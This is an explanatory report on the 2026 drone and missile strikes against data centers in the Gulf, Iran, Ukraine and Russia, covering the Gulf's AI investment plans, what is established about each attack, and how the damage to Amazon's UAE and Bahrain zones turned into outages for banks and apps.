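# AI data centers as targets in war between states

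## What regional AI data centers are and why the Gulf built them

A data center is a building full of networked computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Banks keep accounts in data centers, governments run public services from them, and technology companies use them to build and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models. They have also become targets in war. In the first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business. Attackers also hit data centers in Iran and Russia.

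Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, calls it misguided to treat the strikes on Amazon as the end of the Gulf's AI ambitions, as much of the press did. The buildings that Iran hit were general cloud facilities, the kind that keep banking apps and payment systems running. The Gulf's largest AI campus was still under construction. An attack on an AI campus would do different harm, to different people, than an attack on a general cloud facility.

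### Cloud sites and AI campuses

Most data centers look like warehouses from the outside. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe long halls of server racks (metal frames that hold stacked computers) powered by the local grid, with batteries and industrial generators for power cuts. Cooling equipment removes the heat, and some larger sites use up to 5 million gallons of water a day.

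A general cloud site runs mostly on central processing units, the all-purpose chips found in any computer. A rack of them draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, and a traditional data center might need 20 megawatts. Cloud sites follow the same principles but are bigger when run by hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that operate very large data centers worldwide. An AI site uses graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and a rack of those can draw more than 100 kilowatts. Each rack gives off roughly ten times as much heat, so the site needs different cooling, as well as a much larger power connection, and many older buildings cannot practically be converted. People in the industry call this computing power, above all the specialized chips, "compute".

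AI companies use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model, and the largest models need tens of thousands of chips working together as one machine, often for months. Inference runs the finished model for users, and any site that holds a copy of the model can answer a request. A training cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads. (Vogt and Kollars give 150,000 megawatts, which must be a mistake, since they expect all the world's data centers to add only 100,000 megawatts of demand by 2030.) Vogt and Kollars estimate that an inference facility needs about half as much power as a training facility, but this is a rule of thumb for single sites, and total demand for inference grows with the number of users.

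Amazon's Gulf sites are general-purpose data centers. According to Alexander's *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026), AWS opened the region's first hyperscale cloud data center in Bahrain in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. AWS's customers worldwide include many government departments, universities and businesses, as Fortune (2026) noted after the strikes. In the UAE, AWS rents out ordinary Intel-based servers, such as those described in its *Amazon EC2 M7i instances are now available in the Middle East* (2025).

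The UAE sites probably also held some AI chips. On February 5, 2026, less than four weeks before the strikes, AWS began renting out machines in the UAE with up to eight Nvidia L40S GPUs each. *Amazon EC2 G6e instances now available in the UAE region* (2026) recommends them for running language models and image generators. AWS did not disclose how many it had installed or in which buildings, and it did not list Bahrain among the locations. The strikes may have destroyed some AI hardware, but there is no public evidence that they hit anything like a training cluster.

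### Regions and availability zones

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a cloud company offers as a single location, such as "Middle East (UAE)". Each region contains several availability zones. According to AWS's documentation, each zone consists of one or more data centers, in separate facilities with redundant power and network connections, and fast fiber links join the zones. An application that runs in two zones should stay online when one of them fails. AWS does not automatically copy a customer's data to another region, so customers must arrange that themselves.

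The scheme relies on zones failing one at a time. AWS gives fire, tornadoes and flooding as examples of what might disable a zone. Physical distance protects well against these, but an enemy with enough drones can hit several zones in one night.

AI campuses concentrate the risk further. Marks points out in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that large-scale AI is more economical when power, cooling and fiber connections are on a single site, where one successful strike could damage them all.

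### Why the Gulf wanted them

In January 2026, before the war, Zalayat's *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* described AI as a bet by Saudi Arabia, the UAE and, on a smaller scale, Qatar. Their rulers hope that AI can one day replace oil and gas as a source of growth, regime stability and influence abroad. Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* stresses the leverage a state gains by hosting scarce computing power that other states and companies want.

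The region's clearest advantage was cheap electricity. Saudi Arabia charges cloud operators about 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of about 9 cents for industrial users in the United States, and a Saudi research center estimates that this cuts the lifetime cost of a data center by 30 percent. Marks reports these figures in *The Landlord Question* but doubts that they will hold, because they reflect average costs on existing supply. In the high-growth case, AI data centers would take up to 11.6 percent of Saudi electricity by 2030, and the state would have to keep subsidizing them or pass the cost to someone else. The UAE faces a similar problem. At full size, its planned AI campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Heat also reduces the advantage. A Gulf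 data center draws about 1.8 watts for every watt that reaches a computer, compared with a world average of 1.54, according to figures Alexander takes from the Uptime Institute, an industry body.

A data center's location matters mainly for inference. Soliman calculates that a request from a user in South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach the Gulf and return, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds for the US East Coast. Training gains little from being near users, and Marks sees weak demand for it in the Gulf. The leading American labs have committed most of their training to other providers through 2027, and they have unresolved legal worries about training a model abroad. The Gulf has few announced training partnerships and a substantially larger volume of inference contracts. If that pattern lasts, losing a Gulf campus would interrupt services for users in the surrounding regions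 more than it would slow the development of new models.

### Who pays and who operates

Most of the capital for the new AI campuses comes from Gulf states, whose sovereign wealth funds invest surplus oil and gas revenue and manage over $5 trillion. Abu Dhabi works mainly through two companies, G42 and MGX. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, a brother of the emirate's ruler, formed G42, an AI company, in 2018. G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala set up MGX, an investment company. G42 and MGX own Khazna, which operates most of the UAE's data centers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund launched the company Humain in May 2025. Qatar's fund launched Qai that December, and Qai soon formed a $20 billion venture with the investment firm Brookfield.

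American companies supply the chips and run much of the computing. Soliman writes that in many of these agreements, the Gulf state provides the project capital to induce a hyperscaler to build, which takes much of the risk off the American side. Marks likens Saudi Arabia to a landlord who owns the building and provides the power, while the tenant brings the chips, models and customers. The hyperscalers also spend their own money. Microsoft has announced $15.2 billion of investment in the UAE through 2029.

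Stargate UAE, the best-known of the new projects, is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. It is part of a 5-gigawatt, ten-square-mile campus that the US and UAE presidents unveiled in May 2025. G42 is to build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, using Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The Decoder adds that G42 is funding it. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. Khazna has since finished the two buildings for that first phase, but the facility is only now entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

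Reports of the project's cost vary, partly because of confusion over the name. CNN has put the cost of the Abu Dhabi site at $500 billion, but that figure is for the original Stargate program, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 for data centers in the United States. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) gives $30 billion for the UAE project, which planners are now changing from a single campus to dispersed sites. That figure is at the bottom of Soliman's range of $30 to $50 billion per gigawatt. Alexander gives a lower range of $10 to $20 billion "or more", and the two may differ because they count different amounts of the hardware.

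### American chips and their conditions

None of this could go ahead without US approval, because Nvidia has a near-monopoly on AI chips and the US government controls their export. The government's main worry was China, since G42 had ties to Chinese companies and used equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The Next Web recounts that G42 removed that equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, and that in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 also sold its Chinese holdings, although Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon took them over. US officials still delayed chip exports for the Microsoft partnership because they feared the technology would end up in China, and did not clear them until December 2024.

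The second Trump administration allowed far larger volumes. A 2025 agreement permits the delivery of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The compute on the Abu Dhabi campus is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and the two governments promised to tighten checks on who uses it. But approvals came slowly. The first licenses, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had agreed to matching investments in the United States, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A month later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.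 At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, each company's allotment would use a little over 50 megawatts, about a twentieth of Stargate UAE's capacity.

Humain has said it will not build on Chinese technology. Marks notes that Chinese firms could still rent time on Humain's American chips without breaking this promise.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* describes these conditions as a "loyalty test" with a military logic that bound the Gulf's computing to American strategy and so invited attack. The conditions are well documented, but the military logic is an inference, and the wish to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands explains the terms without it. Whatever Washington intended, the Gulf's flagship AI projects came to depend on American chips and partners, and Iran could see that they did.

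### How much of the world's compute is in the Gulf

There is no reliable figure for the Gulf's share of global AI compute, but the available numbers limit how large it could be. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest AI machines, attributes about 75 percent of their performance in March 2025 to the United States and about 15 percent to China, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries, including the Gulf states. For the start of 2026, Alexander cites an estimate that the United States had around 15 gigawatts of AI compute, about three quarters of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 gigawatts.

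At the end of 2024, the Gulf had around 1 gigawatt of data center capacity of all kinds, installed or under construction. The UAE and Saudi Arabia held about 40 percent each. Marmore MENA's *Is the GCC the Next Global AI Data Centre Hub?* (2026) still put the total at roughly 1 gigawatt in August 2026. If all of it had powered AI chips, the Gulf's share would have been 5 percent. Most of it powered conventional cloud computing, so the actual share when the war began was probably no more than 1 or 2 percent.

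Announced capacity is many times larger. Soliman counts 8 to 10 gigawatts across the plans of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Some published rankings combine planned and operating capacity. For example, The National (2025) reported an analysis that ranked the UAE second in the world in AI computing, with 188,000 AI chips and 6.4 gigawatts of power. That many chips would need only about 0.3 gigawatts, so the 6.4 gigawatts almost certainly included unbuilt sites.

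### What an attacker might want

"Compute is the new oil," Soliman says in the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, and the reasons for attacking an oil refinery can help explain why a state would attack a data center. A state at war might bomb its enemy's refinery so that the enemy's tanks and aircraft run short of fuel. This is denial, an attack meant to reduce what the enemy's forces can do. It might instead want motorists to queue for gasoline and the treasury to lose export income until the enemy no longer thinks the war is worth continuing. This is punishment, an attack meant to make continuing the war more harmful to the enemy or its partners. Or it might set fire to a single storage tank, with little effect on output, to show that its drones can reach the rest. This is a signal, an act meant to show others an intention, a capability or resolve.

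These ideas come from an older literature on coercion. Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguished taking something by brute force from using the power to hurt as a bargaining tool. Schelling argued that hurting an enemy works by making it expect more pain, so a punitive strike nearly always carries a message as well. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) compared twentieth-century bombing campaigns and concluded that punishing civilians seldom made a government give in. Denial had a better record when it convinced the enemy that its plan for winning could no longer succeed.

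Real attacks rarely fit a single purpose. Marks recalls that in 2019 drones and cruise missiles knocked out 5.7 million barrels a day of Saudi crude oil production in a single morning. The strike did little to Saudi Arabia's armed forces, so denial is a poor explanation for it, but it threatened the kingdom's income and demonstrated the attacker's reach. An attacker's purpose is usually easier to infer from its choice of target and later conduct than from the damage. A state that seeks denial has reason to pick the plant that fuels the enemy's army and to strike it again once it is repaired, while a state that wants to send a signal may need only one visible hit.

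## The attacks of 2026 and what is established about them

Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers on March 1, 2026, the second day of the war. By December, attackers had also struck data centers in Iran, Ukraine and Russia, and Iran had threatened many more in the Gulf. The company that runs the site has confirmed the damage in some cases, but in others the only evidence is the attacker's claim, and armed forces at war often exaggerate what they have destroyed.

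### The March strikes on Amazon

In the first attack, one of the best documented, drones damaged three AWS data centers on the same day, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. On its public status page, AWS described the two UAE sites as "directly struck" and blamed the damage in Bahrain on a nearby explosion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes damaged the buildings' structure, cut their power, and in some cases set off fire suppression systems that caused water damage. The sites struck in the UAE were in two of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region. In Bahrain, one zone lost power.

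AWS's statement leaves little doubt that drones hit the UAE sites, and direct hits on two separate Amazon facilities in one day are unlikely to have been accidental. Events in Bahrain are less clear. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, singled out the Bahrain site, saying it had targeted it because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim. Amazon's account is that the site was damaged only by a nearby blast. Both accounts could be true if the drone missed or air defenses brought it down close to the building.

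AWS's operations in Bahrain suffered further damage later in March and in April, but published accounts disagree on the dates. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) refers to "an initial April 30 attack" on the Bahrain data center. This cannot have been the first attack, because AWS had already reported damage there on March 1. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, CNBC, 2026) also places the first damage in March.

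An attack on April 30 would also be surprising because the United States and Iran were observing a ceasefire by April 27, according to a photo caption in The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*. A missile strike on an American company three days later would have been a conspicuous breach. CNN mentions April 30 while describing Amazon's status page, so it may be the date of a notice on that page. Either way, the attacks in Bahrain began on March 1.

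### Strikes on Iranian data centers

On March 11 a missile destroyed a building of the state-owned Bank Sepah on Haghani Street in Tehran. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls the building the bank's digital security center, while other accounts call it a data center. The London-based broadcaster, which is critical of the Iranian government, attributed the report only to information it had received. It also reported that the bank was processing salary payments for military personnel at the time.

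The strike disrupted banking but was probably not the only cause of the outages. Online services at Bank Sepah and at Bank Melli, another state-owned bank, were down for a second day on March 11. The missile had landed only that morning, so the outages must have started earlier. Iran International does not explain why they started.

Accounts differ on how many Iranian data centers were attacked and on who attacked them. CNN writes that the United States attacked one in response to Iran's attacks on its neighbors, but does not name the data center or give evidence that the United States was responsible. It may well be the Bank Sepah building, but Israel was also bombing Iran, and Iran International does not say which country fired the missile. The best-supported account is that either the United States or Israel destroyed one building, at a known address on a known date. Establishing a higher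 count would require at least a second named site.

### Target lists and threats in the spring

On the day of the Bank Sepah strike, the IRGC published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. According to CNN, they included sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces. The IRGC later named 18 companies as targets. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim date its threats against American technology companies to April and name Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google.

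The March list of 29 sites is easier to compare with what Iran later did than the threat against 18 companies is, because an observer can check each site for damage. The threat covers every office, warehouse and data center the companies use in the region, so almost any later strike on an American business could seem to fulfill it.

The IRGC also threatened Stargate UAE, but construction there continued. Iran carried out only a small part of these threats. Besides the strikes on Amazon, there were reports of damage to an Oracle site in Dubai, which CNN's count of attacked data centers neither supports nor rules out. By early August, CNN counted at least five in the region that Iran and the United States had attacked. The count seems to mix sites with attacks, since it includes a second strike on the same Amazon facility in Bahrain. Two sites in the UAE, two attacks in Bahrain and one site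 in Iran already make five without the Oracle site.

### The July strike in Bahrain

Hostilities largely stopped with a memorandum in June, according to Al Jazeera, but the lull lasted a few weeks at most. The second major attack on Amazon came after June. By July 21, the two sides had been attacking each other again for about ten days. President Trump had declared the ceasefire "over", and US forces had struck Iran on ten consecutive nights, as Nicol-Schwarz and Lim report. In mid-September, Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, still saw no sign of the war letting up. By October, Iranian officials were warning about what they would do if the United States attacked again, which suggests that the fighting had paused a second time.

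That attack came on July 21. The IRGC said it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain and destroyed it. Fars and Tasnim, two Iranian news agencies with ties to the IRGC, carried the claim. The Jerusalem Post dates the attack to Monday, July 20, but CNN gives July 21 and Fars reported it that day, so the missiles were probably fired overnight. Cruise missiles usually carry much larger warheads than the kind of drone Iran used in March.

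Iran gave two reasons for the strike. The IRGC called it a response to US attacks on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). CNN cites an Iranian Telegram post that justified the strike on the grounds that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. The two reasons are compatible, since the attacks on Darkhovin could explain the timing and the military contracts could explain the choice of Amazon.

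Iranian missiles probably hit Amazon's site in July, but only the IRGC has said that they destroyed it. Bahrain said it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not specify their targets or the damage. CNBC could not verify the IRGC's claim, and Amazon declined to comment to CNN. CNN treats the strike as fact and mentions satellite images of extensive damage to the AWS facility, but it does not date the images, and the site had already suffered damage in the spring.

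### Warnings since October

The July strike appears to be the most recent attack on a data center in the Gulf, but the threats have continued. Most have come from Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defense and foreign policy. In October, he warned that undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities across the region could be attacked, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026).

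Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, presented the warning as a threat to an enormous American asset. The figure in the title of its *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) may come from investment deals that Gulf governments have announced. CNN reports that six Gulf states have pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investments with the United States. If Press TV's figure refers to those pledges, the equipment now in the region is worth far less.

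Rezaei went further in an interview with CNN that other outlets reported on November 30. He said that if Washington ordered new strikes on Iran, Tehran could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking data centers with links to the United States. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes his reasoning: "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* adds that the threat covered AI data centers still under construction. Three days later, TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) reported Rezaei's statement that Iran had identified a list of American economic targets in the region. It is unclear how far this list overlaps with the 29 targets from March.

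The threat is hard to reconcile with the Gulf's share of the world's AI compute, which is so small that losing it would not stop AI services in the United States. Rezaei's argument makes more sense as a threat to investors, who have committed money to sites that do not yet earn anything.

### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

While Iran was issuing warnings, Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other's data centers on a larger scale. A Russian strike in July had damaged one of Kyiv's key data centers and disrupted several internet providers. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026) cites an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, that the attacks intensified in mid-September.

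The largest disruption followed a drone attack on Kyiv on September 23. About 100,000 households in the city and surrounding region had internet problems, according to the Ukrainian government. The Russian Defense Ministry claimed to have struck two data centers, New-Telco and United DC, and alleged that they supported Ukraine's Defense Ministry and its intelligence and security agencies. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, found no independent confirmation of this, and Ukrainian authorities had not confirmed that Russia hit either site. But Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had targeted major data centers, which he called civilian infrastructure that people need for air raid warnings.

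The companies described the damage more specifically. Utels, an internet provider, reported damage and a loss of power at a Kyiv data center that held its core network equipment. Another provider, Pautina, said the attack had hit several of its sites and temporarily cut off nearly half of its network. A third, Crazy Network, described a strike on a central exchange, where providers pass traffic to one another. Providers often rent space in someone else's building, so Utels and the Russian ministry could be describing the same place under different names.

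More strikes followed within days. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports that Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building containing a Datagroup data center on September 25. Datagroup confirmed the damage but kept its services running from backup sites. The next day an attack forced a Cosmonova data center in another office building to shut down, which interrupted broadcasts by several television channels.

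The Russian Defense Ministry announced on September 27 that it had struck two more Kyiv data centers, belonging to Omega Telecom and to Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecommunications operator. According to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), the ministry said both provided internet services to Ukraine's armed forces. It said the strikes used Geran drones, Russia's version of an Iranian design. On September 28 a drone also hit an office building in Dnipro, but the regional administration did not say which companies used it, so there is no good reason to count it as a data center.

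Totals for this campaign vary. In early October, The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) counted at least eight major data centers attacked in Kyiv since late September. A few days later, Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) counted at least six damaged data centers in Ukraine and listed damage to Kyivstar and the operator Ukrtelecom separately. Six is the safer minimum, because the reports may differ in whether they count telecommunications buildings as data centers or in how they count several companies in one building.

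### Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centers

Ukraine retaliated on the night of October 7 to 8, when drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex confirmed that the site had stopped operating, and a NASA satellite service detected a fire in the town that morning. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, soon acknowledged attacks on Russian data centers, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind." The Sasovo attack is better documented than any of the strikes in Bahrain because statements from the attacker and the operator are consistent with independent satellite data.

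On October 9, Yandex reported an attack on a second data center, in the Kaluga region southwest of Moscow. According to *Second Russian Yandex data center damaged by drone attack in two days* (Moroziuk, 2026), the drones knocked out several of its modules, but part of the site survived.

A third attack, overnight on October 11, shut down Yandex's data center near Vladimir, east of Moscow. Yandex confirmed the complete shutdown and said no one was injured, according to Reuters' *Russia's Yandex Says Data Center in Vladimir Shut Down After Drone Attack* (2026). The regional governor acknowledged an attack on "infrastructure" in a suburb of the city. Two substations went offline, leaving about 5,000 residents without power and interrupting water and heating, according to The Moscow Times' *Дроны атаковали третий дата-центр «Яндекса» за неделю* (2026).

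The strikes on Yandex were part of much larger air raids. Russia's Defense Ministry claimed to have shot down 399 Ukrainian drones on the night of the Sasovo attack and 479 on the night of the Vladimir attack. Even if those figures are inflated, they suggest that air defenses faced hundreds of drones at once. Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure important to large Russian businesses for months, but *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) identifies this as the first time the campaign included data centers.

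Antoniuk puts the combined capacity of the three Yandex sites, which Ukraine attacked within four days, at about 115 megawatts. A month later, The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) estimated that the facilities hit in October accounted for about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. If both figures refer to the same three sites, Russia has a total of about 1 gigawatt, roughly as much as the Gulf.

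On October 14, Ukrainian drones attacked Balakovo, a city on the Volga where Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building a data center. The regional governor reported one death and damage to several residential buildings. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian monitoring channel claimed that the drones had hit the data center, and that the Russian news outlet Astra reached the same conclusion from open-source evidence. Sberbank's first deputy chief executive then confirmed the strike, according to News.gr's *Ουκρανικά drones έπληξαν το μεγαλύτερο κέντρο δεδομένων της Ρωσίας* (2026).

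Headlines called Balakovo Russia's biggest data center based on its planned size. The attack may have delayed future capacity, but it could not have interrupted any existing service. The attack is also the closest precedent for Rezaei's threat against unfinished sites in the Gulf.

Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) lists five sites attacked in five Russian regions by October 23: the three Yandex facilities, the Sberbank site and a server farm of VKontakte, Russia's main social network.

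### Whether the strikes on Amazon were the first

Many accounts treat the strikes on Amazon as the start of physical war against data centers, but their claims differ in scope. CNN states that physical attacks on data centers "are unique to 2026". The Uptime Institute, cited by Tom's Hardware, says only that the March 1 attack was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

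CNN's claim is wrong, because Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data center with a cruise missile early in its invasion, four years before the war on Iran. Ukraine's parliament had changed the law about a week before the invasion to let government data move to the public cloud, and the government then copied much of its data to data centers elsewhere in Europe. These copies may be one reason the attack drew so little attention outside Ukraine.

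In April 2024, Ukrainian hackers reportedly wiped the servers of OwenCloud.ru at a Russian data center. The cloud service had customers in the Russian arms industry. The account came from a source in Ukraine's security services, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. The Moscow Times called Sasovo the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the 2022 invasion, which is consistent with the 2024 hack if "strike" means a physical attack.

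These examples don't contradict the Uptime Institute's claim, because neither the Ukrainian government nor OwenCloud.ru was a hyperscaler. However, the claim is about general cloud computing. The earliest known strike on a site that trains AI models came seven months later, at Sasovo. That data center reportedly houses two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses for training, and Antoniuk places another, Galushkin, at the Vladimir site. Yandex has not disclosed whether the drones damaged any of them.

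## How damage becomes lost service

Yandex has disclosed little about what it lost, but AWS posted a series of notices on its public status page. They show how a drone strike on a building caused bank payments to fail, and why some of the data is permanently lost.

### From impact to outage

At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on March 1, "objects" struck a data center in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department cut the building's power and shut off its generators while it fought the fire, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. AWS was waiting for permission to turn the power back on and expected reconnection to take several hours. Many of the servers inside therefore probably stopped because they had no electricity, even if the impact and fire hadn't damaged them.

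The Stack reported that by the next day a second zone had lost power and the third had connection problems. AWS then confirmed that drones had caused the damage. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* called this a significant departure from AWS's earlier account of falling objects and a temporary power cut.

How long a repair takes depends on the kind of damage. A server that has only lost power will usually restart with its stored files intact, although it loses the contents of its working memory. Water from fire suppression can ruin machines that the fire never reached, and engineers have to dry and test the rest before they can safely switch them on. If the structure is damaged, they may not be able to enter until the building is declared safe. AWS reported all of these problems but has not said how many servers each one put out of action.

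The outage then spread through software. Tom's Hardware lists failures in several of AWS's basic services, including EC2 (virtual computers), S3 (file storage), and the databases RDS and DynamoDB. Other companies build their products on these services, so an app running on a working server in an undamaged zone would still fail if it had to look up a customer's balance in a database that was down.

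### Why the spare capacity failed

AWS designs its regions to survive the loss of one zone, and the UAE region lost two. The second loss does much more harm than the first. Suppose a company spreads its work evenly over three zones. If one fails, each of the others has to do 50% more work, so the company can prepare by never using more than two thirds of its capacity. If two fail, the last zone has to do three times its normal work. Preparing for that would mean keeping two thirds of the servers idle, and few companies would pay for it.

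Many databases keep a copy of the data in each of three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it. This rule stops two halves of a broken network from recording contradictory versions of the same account. But when only one copy is left, the database may reject new transactions even though its data is complete and correct.

The design makes sense if zones fail independently, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the three zones has a 0.1 percent chance of a long outage in any given year. If failures are independent, the chance that at least two zones fail in the same year is about 3 in a million (3 × 0.001² × 0.999 for exactly two, plus 0.001³ for all three).

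If there is also a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that disables two zones at once, the chance of losing at least two zones in a year rises to just over 1 percent, more than 3,300 times higher. Nobody knows the true value of either input, but an attack remains the more likely cause across a wide range of values. Even if its yearly chance were only 1 in 10,000, it would be over 30 times as likely as independent failures to disable two zones. The real gap is probably wider, because the 3 in a million figure for independent failures counts any two outages in the same year, including those that don't overlap and so never leave two zones down at once.

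A fourth zone nearby would add little protection, since an attacker could send more drones. A copy in another region helps far more if the same war cannot reach it. A UAE company that kept its backups in Bahrain, the nearest other AWS region, would have looked well prepared in February, but by the end of April one region was offline and the other was unreliable.

### The Strasbourg fire

An ordinary fire can also disable several data centers if they stand close together. In March 2021 a fire in Strasbourg destroyed one of four adjacent data centers run by the French cloud company OVHcloud and damaged part of another. The other two also went offline because the whole site lost power. The internet monitoring firm Netcraft estimated that 3.6 million websites went down.

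Some OVHcloud customers discovered that their backups had been at the same site as the originals. Facepunch, the studio behind the video game Rust, permanently lost the data on 25 of its European servers.

AWS's zones are far enough apart that a fire in one cannot spread to the next, so its design would probably have withstood an accident like the one in Strasbourg. Recovery was also easier for OVHcloud because the danger ended when the fire was out, and the company had most of the surviving servers running again within weeks. AWS's engineers were trying to repair buildings that Iran might attack again, and Iran did attack again in Bahrain.

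### Banks, payment firms and apps

Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, three of the UAE's largest banks, reported disruptions after the March 1 strikes. The payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, and Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyzes data for other businesses, also reported disruptions. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) and Tom's Hardware list the same companies, but neither gives the length of each company's outage.

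AWS's own services were still down the morning after the attack, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. A customer's outage could be much shorter or longer. A company with a working copy of its systems in Europe might have been back within hours, while one without a copy had to wait for AWS or rebuild. "Disruption" also covers a wide range of problems, since a bank's app can fail while its branches and cash machines keep working. The list is good evidence that the strikes affected everyday civilian services across the UAE, but it does not show how badly.

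Abuwasel, a lawyer who practices in the UAE courts, adds that many of the affected companies had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and did not know that their work ran through it. AWS customers choose which region hosts their work, so these companies probably relied on a supplier that had chosen the Gulf. Abuwasel does not name any of them, so it is hard to judge how common this was.

### What could move abroad

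On March 2, AWS told customers to move important data out of the UAE region. It advised them to activate their disaster recovery plans, use remote backups to restore anything they could not reach, and consider shifting to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. AWS had been advising customers to leave since the second day of the outage, though some reports in September presented that advice as new.

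Software that keeps no records of its own, such as the program that displays a shop's web pages, is the easiest to move. The company usually has a copy of the code elsewhere and can run it on rented machines in Frankfurt or Mumbai. Users in the Gulf then wait a fraction of a second longer for each page, which few would notice. Moving a database is harder because the new site needs an up-to-date copy of every record. A bank that restored last night's backup would have no record of today's payments until it rebuilt them from other sources.

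Most customers managed to move. AWS said in September that they had restored backups or copied data that was still accessible. In an earlier notice quoted by Tom's Hardware, AWS said that some workloads in the UAE were still working normally, so parts of the region stayed up long enough for customers to copy their data out.

Customers without a remote backup had fewer options, because nobody can copy data over the network from a building that has no power and damaged servers. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that AWS leaves remote backups to its customers. Many customers had probably treated the three zones as backup enough, which would have been reasonable against any accident that AWS had planned for.

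Data residency laws stopped some customers from preparing. Governments in the Gulf increasingly require certain public services and sensitive data to stay inside their borders. Abuwasel explains that these rules also reach private firms, because accountants, logistics companies and IT suppliers must keep their data in the country to bid for government contracts. Such a company may have had its original data and its backup in the same region, and moving them abroad in an emergency could have broken the residency rules. Ukraine avoided this problem by changing its law about a week before the Russian invasion.

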